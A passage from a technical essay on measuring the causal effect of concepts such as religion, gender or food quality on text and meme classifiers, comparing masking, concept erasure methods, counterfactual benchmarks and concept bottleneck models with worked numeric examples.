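Sparing w turns the first mask into the second and lowers the estimate from nearly right to half the true value. Deleting v as well as w instead raises the estimate from 0.45 to 0.70. Fixing only one of the first mask's two errors can therefore make the estimate worse.

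The errors can also add up. If w lowers the score by 0.2 instead of raising it, the true effect is still 0.5 and R is still 0.25, but D is now −0.2. The first mask then gives an estimate of 0.05, so the classifier appears to ignore religion almost entirely.

The size of R depends on how heavily the classifier weights the remaining traces, so a probe's accuracy on masked inputs is weak evidence of that size. R must be zero if masking X and X0 produces the same input, but this is hard to check without X0.

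Masking can also change a classifier's score by making the input look unfamiliar. In *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) tried to keep such side effects out of their estimates for models that score surveillance video for crimes and accidents. One network summarises a video as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes, and a second rebuilds the video's features from a noisy copy, guided by the graph. The researchers rebuilt each video's features once with the full graph and once with some nodes removed, then compared the two scores. Any damage that rebuilding does to both versions should largely cancel.

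Removing the chains of events that lead to an outcome changed the scores of all six models far more than removing the same number of random nodes, although both removals moved the features about equally far, so general damage is unlikely to explain the difference. But the noisy copy comes from the original video, so traces of the removed events could survive in both versions. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev therefore interpret the change in score as dependence on the content that the graph controls, not as the effect of removing a concept. When they left out the part of the first network's training that separates full graphs from masked ones, the two kinds of removal had indistinguishable effects.

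### When either cue is enough

In the first example, the caption and the picture each add 0.25 to the score, so a researcher could mask them one at a time and add the results. This fails if the classifier needs only one of the two cues:

f = 0.1 + 0.5 · max(t, v)

A meme with religion in both the caption and the picture scores 0.6. The score stays at 0.6 when only the caption is masked, because v is 1, and when only the picture is masked, because t is 1. Both estimates of the effect are therefore zero. Removing religion from both places would lower the score to 0.1, so the true effect is 0.5. In the identity, D is 0 and R is 0.5.

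The opposite happens if the classifier needs both cues, as with the skunk meme:

f = 0.1 + 0.5 · t · v

Masking either cue now lowers the score by the full 0.5. Adding the two estimates gives 1.0, twice the true effect. A researcher who masks one modality at a time can therefore estimate anything from zero to twice the true effect, depending on how the classifier combines the modalities.

An estimate of zero from masking the caption can still be correct as the effect of the religious word while the mosque stays in the picture. If the same caption appeared over a photograph of a car park, the word's effect would be 0.5, because the effect of one cue depends on the values at which the others are fixed. The total effect measures what happens when every expression of the concept changes together. It is the estimate needed to find out whether the classifier treats religious memes differently,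 while the effect of the one cue is enough to find out whether rewording a caption would help.

The total effect can also run through other concepts. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) generated interviews with fictional nurses from a causal graph in which a nurse's gender influences the department. In one example, changing the gender of James, a psychiatric care nurse, to female also changed the department to intensive care, and the new interview mentions both changes. A classifier's response to the new interview therefore includes its response to the new department.

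This choice can change the error without changing the mask. In the additive example, suppose that religion causes w, so a meme without religion would also lack w. Then f(X0) is 0.1 and the true total effect is 0.7. The mask that deletes t and w still gives an estimate of 0.45, but deleting w no longer counts as damage, so D is 0. R is still 0.25, so the estimate, which looked nearly right before, is now 0.25 too low.

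### CausaLM: forgetting one concept and keeping another

In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce both errors by changing the representation. They distinguished a treated concept, whose effect they wanted to measure, from a control concept, which tends to occur with it and should stay in the representation. In their main example, the adjectives in a political article depend partly on which politician it discusses. To measure the effect of the adjectives, they had to remove information about the adjectives from the representation while keeping information about the politician.

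Before BERT learns to classify anything, the method continues its original language training with two added tasks. BERT learns to predict the control concept, while gradient reversal trains it to make the treated concept unpredictable. The method then trains one classifier on the original BERT and another on the altered BERT, and compares their outputs on the same texts.

The estimated effect is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the classes. If the original classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second classifier gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. Taking absolute values prevents opposite changes from cancelling, but it also means the estimate can never be negative. Random differences between the two classifiers therefore push the estimate up when the true effect is close to zero.

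Training a second classifier can also introduce a systematic error. Suppose the altered representation removes t and v from the additive example and keeps w intact, so R and D are both zero. With t and v missing, the new classifier may give w more weight. If that weight rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the new classifier's score is 0.6 and the estimated effect is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, although the concept's true effect on the original classifier is 0.5.

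To test the method against known effects, Feder and colleagues used templates to build 33,738 sentences, each about a person's mood. They could change the person's gender by swapping the name and pronouns, or the apparent race by swapping the name alone. The change in the original classifier's output after such a swap is the true effect. They made three versions of the data, in which gender or race was unrelated, weakly related or more strongly related to the mood labels. The last column shows the estimates from nullspace projection, which deletes the directions that linear probes find.

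| Concept | Relation to the label | True effect | CausaLM | Nullspace projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | None | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender | Weak | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.331 |
| Gender | Stronger | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race | None | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race | Weak | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.621 |
| Race | Stronger | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates were never off by more than 0.039. That error is small relative to the larger effects, but in the balanced data it made the effect of race look more than three times its true size. Some of this excess may come from comparing two separately trained classifiers.

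In the balanced data, nullspace projection overestimated the effect of race by a factor of 42. It also ranked race above gender, although the true effect of gender was about six times that of race. As the relation between race and mood became stronger, the true effect of race rose almost 25-fold, but the estimate rose only from 0.591 to 0.650. Feder and colleagues suggest that nullspace projection overestimates because it doesn't protect the control concepts. If so, its estimates for race mostly measured the effect of removing other information along with race.

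*MUtE* (2026) points out that the goal of removing a concept doesn't determine a unique eraser. Two erasers can both reduce R to zero, leaving nothing of the concept, and still differ in D, so they can give different effects for the same classifier. The paper chooses the eraser that preserves the most other information. Assuming a perfect predictor, this choice also determines a way to turn a representation into its counterfactual.

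Feder and colleagues checked whether the treated concept had been removed from the altered BERT's representation by training new classifiers to predict it. For gender and adjectives, these classifiers did only slightly better than chance. The researchers warn that the check shows only how well one kind of classifier can use the remaining information and doesn't directly measure that information. They therefore recommend it as a sanity check when the true effect is unknown.

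They ran a similar check on the control concepts, which became only 2 to 10 percentage points harder to predict. They note that untested concepts may have been affected more. When they estimated the effect of a topic in film reviews, protecting a second related topic changed the result only slightly, from 0.207 to 0.190 in the balanced data. This suggests that the estimate is stable, but its accuracy can't be checked because the topic's true effect is unknown.

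The tests on gender and race also compare two different changes. The true effect comes from replacing one gender with another, while CausaLM removes information about gender altogether. The experiment on adjectives avoids this mismatch because its true effect comes from deleting the adjectives from the texts. CausaLM's estimates were slightly too low in all three versions of that experiment, for example 0.385 when the true effect was 0.397.

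### Reviews rewritten by people

Template sentences contain few of the indirect clues that make masking difficult. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built a more realistic test from 2,299 restaurant reviews. They asked workers to rewrite each review as if one aspect of the meal, such as the food or the service, had been different, and to keep everything else the same. Other versions left the aspect out. Five workers then labelled every aspect in each text and rated the review from one to five stars. The full collection contains 15,089 texts.

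The rewritten reviews show how much an effect depends on what replaces the concept. The table gives average changes in stars for people's ratings and for a trained BERT classifier's predictions.

| Change to the review | People's rating | BERT's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food, bad to good | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Food, bad to not mentioned | +1.37 | +1.00 |
| Food, good to not mentioned | −1.02 | −0.82 |
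| Service, bad to good | +0.98 | +1.42 |

Changing the food in a review from bad to good raises BERT's rating by 1.90 stars. Removing mentions of food changes the rating by about half as much, raising it for some reviews and lowering it for others, so a researcher who masked every mention and averaged over equal numbers of good and bad reviews would find an effect of only about 0.09 stars. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures how concepts affect language models' answers by having a second model rewrite each question, sometimes replacing the concept and sometimes removing it.

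Abraham and colleagues used the rewritten reviews to compare methods for estimating individual effects. Most methods did worse than a simple baseline that uses no masking. To estimate how bad food would change the score of a review with good food and rude service, the baseline finds another real review with bad food and rude service and subtracts one score from the other. A separate classifier labels the aspects, so the baseline doesn't need human labels.

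Nullspace projection matched the baseline at predicting the direction of an effect across the rating classes, but not its size. CausaLM didn't match the baseline on any of the three error measures, despite its good results on the template sentences. The comparison was somewhat unfair to both methods, because they can estimate only the effect of removing a concept. Many test cases instead changed a concept's value from good to bad, and neither method received the new value.

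The success of matching is consistent with the identity, which gives an error of E[f(X0) − f(X*)] when X* is the matched review. Because X* is a real review, it contains no partly removed concept and doesn't look unfamiliar to the classifier. But it can differ from X0 in ways the labels don't cover, such as length, price or the writer's mood. These differences add noise to individual estimates, and they cancel in an average only if they are unrelated to the concept.

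### Counterfactuals from a known causal graph

Human rewrites are an imperfect ground truth. A worker who changes the food in a review from good to bad may leave in a sentence about wanting to return, which a guest who had eaten badly wouldn't have written. Toker and colleagues therefore generate texts from a causal graph they wrote themselves. The graph sets the value of each concept, and GPT-4o turns the values into a text using a fixed template and a fictional person's background. To make a counterfactual, they change one concept, update whatever depends on it, and have GPT-4o generate a new text with the same template and background.

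They built three datasets this way: the interviews with nurses, posts describing medical symptoms, and personal statements from job applicants. They tested LEACE only on the medical posts, because a symptom can be absent but a nurse's age can't. The table shows those results. An error of 0 is perfect. The last column is how often the method correctly identified which of two changes had the larger effect on a class's probability, so guessing would give about 0.5.

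| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, using a model trained on the task | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Matching, using predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |

LEACE ranked the effects for individual texts no better than chance. Its figures cover only three of the five classifiers in the study because it needs access to a model's internals, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The symptoms in these posts share a cause, the disease, so erasing one symptom probably also removes information about others. Other wording may also still reveal the erased symptom, and the scores don't distinguish between these two errors.

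LEACE was more useful for ranking symptoms by their average effect. For one classifier, it identified two of the three most important symptoms, while the best matching method identified all three. Errors in individual estimates can partly cancel in an average, so a method may rank concepts reasonably well but still explain individual decisions badly.

Counterfactuals written by a language model performed poorly, although in earlier findings on the restaurant reviews they had beaten matching. Toker and colleagues argue that language models are good at imitating the small edits that human workers make, but not at predicting how a change would spread through the causal graph. Their data support this only partly. On the job applications, they compared a prompt that held all other concepts fixed with one that allowed dependent concepts to change. They recommend the second, but its error was slightly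 higher, at 0.57 compared with 0.54. Allowing dependent concepts to change helps only if the language model changes them correctly.

Matching also has an advantage in this benchmark that it might not have elsewhere, because it draws its comparison texts from the same artificial process that produced the true counterfactuals. The best version finds similar texts using DeBERTa, a language model related to BERT, after training it on the task. Its average error was 0.16 when the classifier under study was also a DeBERTa model, but 0.48 when it was GPT-4o. Similarity measured with one model probably predicts that model's outputs better than another model's.

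With the known counterfactuals, researchers can also tell whether a small effect arises because the classifier hardly uses a concept or because the method failed to remove it. In the interviews, changing a nurse's gender shifted the predictions of a trained DeBERTa classifier by a total of 1.19 across the classes, compared with 0.23 for Llama 3.1, which had no training on the task. The small effect for Llama is real, because the text had changed completely from one gender to the other. With masking alone, a small effect could equally mean that Llama had inferred the gender from the rest of the interview.

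### Concepts that nobody labelled

All these methods need a list of concepts, which may be incomplete. *MCCE* (Gao and Chen, 2024) studies how a missing concept distorts the estimated effects of those listed. It assumes that the classifier's output is a weighted sum of concepts, as in the additive example, so a researcher can estimate the weights with a regression, without masking anything.

Suppose the researcher has labels for religion in the caption, t, but not for religion in the picture, v. The picture shows religion in 80% of memes whose caption does and in 20% of the others, and w is unrelated to t. A regression on t alone gives a weight of

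0.25 + 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.40

The regression overestimates the caption's own effect, which is 0.25, because it attributes part of the picture's effect to the caption. Masking the caption would give exactly 0.25, but this excludes the picture's effect. Neither method gives the total effect of 0.5.

Gao and Chen try to recover the missing information from the text itself. They take a language model's representation of each text and subtract everything the labelled concepts can predict linearly. They turn the remainder into several "pseudo-concepts" and add these to the regression.

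They tested this on the restaurant reviews by hiding the labels for one or two of the four aspects. For a BERT classifier, the error of an ordinary regression rose from 1.10 with one hidden aspect to 1.29 with two. With the pseudo-concepts, the error was 0.99 and 1.02, respectively. A competing method, the Causal Proxy Model, did about as well, but it requires training on pairs of original and rewritten reviews, which are rarely available.

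The pseudo-concepts probably don't help by correcting the labelled concepts' weights. The labelled concepts can't linearly predict any part of the pseudo-concepts, so adding the pseudo-concepts to a least-squares regression leaves those weights unchanged. In the meme example, the weight on the caption would still be 0.40.

The improvement more likely comes from how Gao and Chen calculate an effect. They subtract the classifier's actual output for the original review from the regression's prediction for the changed concepts, so any error in the regression's prediction for that review becomes part of the estimated effect. The pseudo-concepts make these predictions more accurate, which lowers the error in the estimated effects for individual reviews even if the bias from the missing concept remains.

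## A case examined: the meme classifier with removable concepts

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues built a meme classifier whose concepts a researcher can switch off one at a time, while the meme itself stays unchanged.

### From 18 concepts to an effect score

Three postgraduate students each compiled a list of concepts from the memes, adding a new one only when it was not already on the list. The researchers kept the list that was most similar to the memes according to CLIP. Its 18 concepts include "holocaust", "racism", "misogynistic" and "funny", and each has a vector of 768 numbers. The classifier receives a weighted sum of these vectors:

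L = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₈c₁₈

Here cᵢ is the vector for concept i and wᵢ is its weight. Each weight has one part that is the same for every meme and another that depends on the caption. The word "Muslims" in the Ramadan meme could therefore raise the weight of "anti-muslim". The classifier uses L, the text T and the image V to compute f, the probability that the meme is offensive.

To remove concept i, the researchers set wᵢ to zero, which changes L to L₋ᵢ. The concept's effect score is

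|f(T, V, L₋ᵢ) − f(T, V, L)|

If switching off "anti-muslim" lowers the probability for the Ramadan meme from 0.70 to 0.66, the score is 0.04. A rise to 0.74 would give the same score, so the score doesn't show whether a concept made the meme look more offensive or less.

In the causal diagram behind the method, influence runs only from the text and image to the concepts. Under that assumption, it is correct to leave the text and image unchanged when removing a concept. But the assumption fits the added vectors better than it fits religion, since someone who jokes about Ramadan chooses the words and photograph because of the topic.

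It is also unclear how closely the vectors match their names. The paper's training procedure doesn't compare the weights with the students' labels, so nothing forces the weight of "anti-muslim" to be high for anti-Muslim memes and low for others.

### What gradient reversal leaves open

To address the concern about information left in the text and image, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues use gradient reversal. They argue that it prevents the text and image alone from deciding the class, which forces the model to rely on the explicit concepts. They also use a projection, which they call de-confounding, to stop the remaining concepts from standing in for the removed one, as "nazism" might otherwise do for "holocaust".

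For the first part, VisualBERT processes each meme twice, once without L and once with it. Gradient reversal trains the output of the first pass, and L itself, to be uninformative about whether the meme is offensive. The final classifier uses the output of the second pass, which has to remain informative.

The reversal therefore targets the task label rather than the concept. Suppose half of the offensive memes and half of the harmless ones mention a religion. A first-pass output that revealed only religion would be useless for predicting offensiveness, so the adversary would not penalize it, even though the concept would be fully recoverable. Even for the task label, an adversary at chance is weak evidence of removal, as the earlier experiments on tweets showed. The paper reports no new attacker for either the task label or the concept.

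A more serious problem is that the second pass gives the classifier the full meme again. Consider a classifier that computes

f = 0.1 + 0.6 · r · s

where r is 1 if the text or image expresses religion, and s is 1 if the model receives any concept vectors at all. Suppose L is the same for every meme. Without L, every meme scores 0.1, so the text and image alone can't decide the class. L alone can't decide it either. But when the model receives both, religious memes score 0.7 and the others score 0.1.

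This classifier meets both conditions of the gradient reversal, but it uses the concept vectors only to set s to 1. Setting the weight of "anti-muslim" to zero leaves 17 other vectors in L, so s is still 1 and the effect score is 0, although the true effect of religion is 0.6. There is no evidence that the real classifier works this way, but the training doesn't rule it out.

### What the projection leaves open

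To construct the projection, the researchers train a matrix to reconstruct each removed vector cᵢ from L₋ᵢ. They then project all the concept vectors onto the matrix's nullspace, the set of vectors it maps to zero. They prove that this matrix can't reconstruct anything from the projected vectors. The proof doesn't cover other matrices, so a new one trained on the projected vectors might succeed.

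Another problem is that successful reconstruction is not evidence that one concept can substitute for another. Let c₁ = (1, 0) and c₂ = (0, 1), with both weights equal to 1. Removing the first concept leaves (0, 1), and removing the second leaves (1, 0), so a matrix that swaps the two coordinates reconstructs the missing vector in both cases. The two concepts have nothing in common, and the matrix succeeds only because, with two concepts, the one that remains identifies the one that was removed.

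The swapping matrix turns only (0, 0) into zero, so the projection would replace both concept vectors with zeros. Real concept vectors have many more entries and the learned matrix is only approximate, so parts of them may remain. Still, the projection can remove far more than the overlap between related concepts.

It can also remove too little, because it doesn't change how the weights depend on the caption. Suppose the word "Muslims" raises the weight of "terrorism" from 0.2 to 0.6. After someone switches off "anti-muslim", "terrorism" keeps its higher weight in L, which is a clue that the caption contains "Muslims". Even a perfect projection would leave "Muslims" and the mosque in VisualBERT's other inputs.

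The paper's answer therefore doesn't resolve the concern. The score measures how much one added vector contributes while the meme stays fixed. An appendix supports this reading by showing that the score corresponds to a standard attribution method that compares each concept vector with a vector of zeros. The score may help debug this classifier, but a low score can't show that the classifier doesn't use the concept. In terms of the earlier identity, the residual response can be as large as the whole true effect. The paper reports no probe for a concept after its removal, so the amount of remaining information is unknown.

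### What the results show

The classifier reached an F1 of 70.36% on 660 test memes, outperforming some of the original benchmark models. The paper gives no F1 for the same classifier without the concept vectors, so it isn't clear whether the vectors helped.

To check whether the effect scores make sense, the researchers had annotators mark the relevant concepts in the offensive test memes, then compared these with the five highest-scoring concepts for each meme. Recall is the share of the relevant concepts that appear in the top five, and precision is the share of the top five that are relevant.

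| Version | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Without the projection | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Without gradient reversal | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Without caption-dependent weights | 0.21 | 0.14 |

These recalls are close to the 5/18, or 0.28, expected from picking five of the 18 concepts at random. The order within the top five doesn't help either. For the full method, precision averaged over the top one, two, three, four and five concepts is 0.17, about the same as the precision for all five.

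A fixed list of concepts might do much better. The five most common concepts other than "funny" make up 48% of the non-"funny" labels in the students' annotations. If the test memes have a similar mix, naming those five for every meme would find nearly half of the relevant labels.

The projection also made the average effect scores of the 18 concepts nearly equal. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues regard this as an advantage because, without the projection, a few concepts often dominated the top five whatever the meme showed, which they interpret as bias. They also argue that the projection is right in principle, because a representation isn't a true counterfactual if one can recover the removed concept from it. They therefore prefer to use the projection despite its lower recall.

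It is reasonable to worry that a few concepts dominate, and the slightly higher recall without the projection could come from naming common concepts every time. But there is no reason to expect a classifier to rely equally on 18 concepts. The projection would also produce near-equal averages if it had erased most of what distinguishes the vectors, and the near-random rankings are consistent with that.

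In another test, the researchers trained a simple model to predict the classifier's decisions from its ranked concepts. The simple model's F1 was 0.46 with concepts ranked by effect score and 0.68 with concepts ranked by DeepLIFTSHAP, an attribution method. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues reply that a ranking can help to predict decisions without identifying their causes. That is true, but it leaves the effect scores with little support from either test.

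The students' labels are also a problem. The students could see which training memes were offensive and were told to mark the harmless ones as "funny". They gave 3,000 memes this label, so "funny" means almost the same as "harmless". Similarly, "anti-muslim" includes a judgement that "mentions Islam" doesn't. A probe trained on these labels could score well just by recognising offensive memes, so testing the removal properly would require new labels.

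### Named concepts with a side channel

Other researchers have studied the same design problem in concept bottleneck models. A strict bottleneck predicts a list of named concepts, such as "has a red wing", then predicts the task label, such as the species of bird, from those concepts alone. If the list omits something important, the model becomes less accurate. Many models therefore add a side channel, also called a residual, which passes extra information from the input to the final predictor. In the meme classifier, the side channel is the entire meme.

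A side channel can greatly improve accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained models to identify birds with only 22 named concepts. A strict bottleneck was right 47.6% of the time, and a model with 500 extra numbers was right 73.3% of the time. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* reports an increase from 68.4% to 91.8% on animal photographs with nine concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also keeps a residual, because removing it lowered the model's score on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, from about 0.36 to 0.31.

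But the channel can carry the named concepts as well as the missing information. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives an example in which the task label is the XOR of two concepts. A linear final layer can't compute the XOR from the concepts alone. Training can solve the problem by putting "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first" into the side channel. The decision then depends on the channel even though the list of concepts is complete.

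This makes changing a concept inside the model less effective. Correcting a wrongly predicted concept should normally improve the final prediction, but in the bird experiments in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, correcting more concepts hardly improved the final predictions of a model with a 500-number side channel. The model predicted the concepts about as well as the other versions did, so the likely reason is that its final layer relied little on them.

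*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports a related pattern. Models that give each concept a long vector instead of one number gain less from correct concepts than strict bottlenecks do. The paper cautions that this smaller gain doesn't directly measure leakage.

### Training the model to use its concepts

One remedy is an intervention loss, which penalises wrong final predictions when the model receives the true values of all the named concepts. With this loss, models with 500 extra numbers responded strongly to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that leakage can be benign if the side channel supplies information the concepts lack and each concept's own information stays in its designated place.

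As evidence, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each bird species. Models trained with the intervention loss shared an average of 4.31 of these inputs with a strict bottleneck, and models trained without it shared 2.01. Two strict bottlenecks trained from different random starting points shared 4.45.

A model can respond well to corrections and still have a copy of the concept in its side channel. Suppose

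f = 0.1 + 0.3c + 0.3z

where c is the named concept and z is a copy in the side channel. Correcting c improves the prediction, but switching c off lowers the score by only 0.3, although the concept's full effect is 0.6. Such a copy would violate Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for benign leakage, but they are hard to check because they involve the mutual information of long vectors.

Debot and Marra instead measure how often the prediction stays the same when they replace the side channel's contents with values unrelated to the input. Models trained only for accuracy did poorly on this test, even when the concepts were enough for the task. Adding a penalty for relying on the channel made the models depend more on the concepts. In a linear model that predicts whether a celebrity looks young, the penalty lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

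Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, also regularise the side channel to keep predictions grounded in concepts. Debot and Marra tested the dropout used in that approach and found that it helped less than their own penalty. A comparable test of the meme classifier would keep L and replace the text and image, but Bandyopadhyay and colleagues don't report one.

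Correcting a concept while the side channel stays fixed can make predictions worse. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that the harm can be arbitrarily large even when a model comes very close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions. The final predictor may react badly to a new combination of concept and side channel. They also found that the intervention loss reduces the harm from correcting every concept but doesn't reliably prevent harm from correcting only a few. Their remedy adds a penalty whenever correcting another concept increases the error.

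The meme classifier may have a similar problem. After someone switches off "anti-muslim", the caption still includes the word "Muslims", but L no longer contains the vector that normally accompanies it. This unusual combination could account for part of the effect score.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* addresses the mismatch by learning how the concepts and the side channel vary together, so that correcting a concept also updates the related parts of the side channel. The update is only as good as the relationships the model has learned. If the model has missed a relationship, the corresponding part of the side channel stays unchanged. In the meme classifier, the equivalent would be to change the caption and the picture along with the concept vector.

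### Removing the side channel

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier for text and images that has no side channel. A news article's label for a concept is the sum of the concept's similarity to the text and its similarity to the picture. The classifier has to decide from a list of these numbers.

Named concepts can still leak information, because a predicted value for "athletic performance" might also reveal whether an article is about food or technology. To reduce this, Moreau and colleagues use a measure from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025):

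leakage = [I(ĉ;Y) − I(c;Y)] / Ent(Y)

Here ĉ is the predicted concept, c is the true one, and Ent(Y) is the entropy of the task label. The measure shows how much more the predicted concept reveals about the label than the true concept would. Adding a penalty based on this measure lowered average leakage on the news data from 0.279 to 0.075.

The smaller version of the classifier was right 97.7% of the time on four news categories, compared with 98.5% for an unrestricted model. On 15 bird species, it was right 79.3% of the time, compared with 91.3%, so removing the side channel can reduce accuracy considerably. Applied to memes, this design would force information from both the word "Muslims" and the mosque through the named concepts. Switching off "mentions a religion" could then block both, unless another concept, such as "historic building", also carried the information.

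### Whether CAuSE changes the picture

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) explains an existing classifier in words, without retraining it or adding concept vectors. The language model GPT-2 receives the classifier's representation H and writes a sentence such as "offensive because it promotes harmful stereotypes". During training, a copy of the classifier's final layers must reproduce the original decision from GPT-2's output.

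The researchers also swap a random 20% of the neuron values in the original final layers between two inputs and make the same swap in the copy. Training encourages matching responses from the original layers and the copy. The swap intervenes directly on the classifier, but the random neurons don't represent a named concept.

The researchers test the explanations by altering H until the classifier changes its decision, then checking whether the explanation changes to match. For VisualBERT on the Hateful Memes data, the method produced a usable answer in 55.6% of cases, and the F1 for those answers was 47.9%. The harmonic mean of the two was 51.5%, compared with 38.9% for a version trained only to imitate the reference explanations.

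This evaluation compares decisions, not the reasons in the explanations. For one antisemitic meme, *CAuSE* correctly gave the classifier's decision as "offensive" but explained that the meme promoted negative stereotypes about Muslims. The paper attributes such errors to historical context that appears in neither the text nor the image. The 2025 work doesn't remove a concept such as religion, train a probe for it or compare the meme with a version that lacks it, so it doesn't answer the question about the earlier effect scores.

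## How to test whether an effect estimate can be trusted

Suppose masking religion in a set of memes lowers a classifier's average hatefulness score by 0.10. The classifier may respond only weakly to religion, or the mask may have missed most of the clues to it. To find out which, a researcher can edit the memes instead of masking them, try the method on a concept whose effect is already known, or change the concept in steps. The researcher can also calculate how strongly the classifier would have to respond to the leftover clues for the conclusion to change.

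### Editing the text and the image together

The most direct check is to make the counterfactual meme that masking only approximates. For the Ramadan meme, an editor might change the caption to "Photographers waiting for sunset like" and replace the mosque and its shadow with a lighthouse.

If the researcher also applies the original mask to the edited meme, the scores separate the two errors in the masking estimate. The numbers here are invented:

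| Version of the meme | Score before masking | Score after masking |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Edited | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Masking gives an effect of 0.10, while editing gives 0.40. The residual response is 0.60 − 0.28 = 0.32, and the collateral damage is 0.30 − 0.28 = 0.02. The masking estimate is therefore too low almost entirely because of clues that remain after masking.

This works only if the editor changes religion and nothing else, which is hard to automate. In *Labels or Input?*, Singh, Jaidka and Mukerjee (2025) made 2,479 harmless versions of memes from the Hateful Memes data. A language model picked out memes in which only the caption was hateful. Another model described the picture, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the caption to be harmless and fit that description, and Gemini generated a new meme with the new caption and a similar picture.

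Annotators then checked 200 pairs. Seven of the new memes had no caption, which at the same rate would mean about 87 in the full set. Others had misspelled words, a caption that didn't fit the picture, or a face that pointed the wrong way. One original showed a person with a disability, but the new version didn't. An error like this could badly distort an effect estimate, because hateful memes often target disabled people. A drop in the score could be due to the missing disability rather than the new caption.

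These pairs also change a meme's hostility while keeping the religion the same. A hateful meme about Muslims could become a harmless one about Muslims, and the difference in score would show how the classifier responds to hostile wording. Singh and colleagues used the new memes for training and did not compare them with a masking estimate. Adding them raised the F1 of their best model from 69.6 to 71.3, although some of this gain may come from the larger training set.

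Edits to images alone can be much cleaner. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious patch of skin with blue or purple ink before a biopsy, so a model can use the ink as a shortcut for predicting cancer. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of plain skin and drew dots resembling this ink on them with ordinary graphics software. They compared the probability that OpenFlamingo, a small multimodal model from 2023, assigned to "malignant" before and after the edit. The dots raised this probability on darker skin whether or not the prompt included example cases, but on lighter skin only when it had no examples.

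The software changes only the pixels under the dots, so nothing else can explain the difference. The researchers also found lower probabilities for pictures of faces and necks than for plain skin, but they generated those pictures separately, so the two sets may differ in other ways.

A researcher who uses an image generator to remove religious content from a meme also needs a control edit, in which the same tool regenerates the meme with that content intact. If the original meme scores 0.70, the control scores 0.64, and the version without religious content scores 0.30, then regeneration alone lowered the score by 0.06, and the better estimate of the effect is 0.64 − 0.30 = 0.34. This correction assumes that the tool makes similar accidental changes to both edited versions.

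Even perfect edits cover only the memes that can be edited. A meme is easy to edit if religion appears in one word and one building, but if the whole joke depends on religion, there may be no sensible version without it, and researchers will tend to drop the meme. The remaining memes are the ones where masking was most likely to work anyway.

### Planting a concept with a known effect

Another option is to build artificial inputs in which a clean edit is always possible, as Goyal and colleagues did with coloured bars. Janizek and colleagues used this approach to test their method, visual concept ranking, before applying it to skin images. The method uses a CLIP-type model to score how well each image matches a word such as "tattoo". It then finds the direction in OpenFlamingo's representation that best predicts these scores, and calculates how a small step along that direction would change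 the probability of an answer. Although this isn't masking, it can fail in a similar way if the direction misses part of the concept or includes something else.

The researchers drew simple images that differed in one of eight features, such as color (red or green), shape (square or circle) or position (left or right). They trained copies of OpenFlamingo on data in which the feature was associated with the answer to different degrees. A model may not use a feature even when it is associated with the answer, so they measured the feature's true effect by changing it in the images.

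Across 800 combinations of feature, association and training sample, the method's estimates had a correlation of 0.53 with the true effects. The correlation was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs, but the two pairs that concerned position (left or right, and top or bottom) had no significant positive correlation. The method is therefore unreliable for position, which would have been hard to discover from skin photographs.

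In a harder test, a feature associated with one answer during training was associated with the opposite answer in the images used to examine the model. Visual concept ranking still got the direction of the feature's effect right in 92% of 60 runs, compared with 18% for a method that used only correlations between image content and the model's output.

These results are evidence that the method can tell strong effects from weak ones, but not that it can measure their size. A method whose estimates were always a tenth of the true effect would still have a perfect correlation. For two of the pairs, the researchers also replaced the words they had expected to use after those words gave no significant result. For example, they used "spots" for filled shapes. This probably makes the correlation look somewhat better than it would for a concept whose effect nobody knew.

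To test a mask on memes, a researcher could plant the same concept in the captions and the pictures, for example as a made-up word and a small symbol. The training data would teach a classifier to associate both with hatefulness. Removing both gives the total effect, and masking only the word shows how much of that effect the mask misses.

A method that fails this easy test with a planted symbol is unlikely to work for religion. Passing is weaker evidence that the method will work, because a planted symbol has an exact location and no synonyms, while religion can appear in a name, a building or the time of day. Training on planted data also produces a new classifier, which may combine text and image differently from the one the researcher wants to explain.

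### Changing the concept in steps

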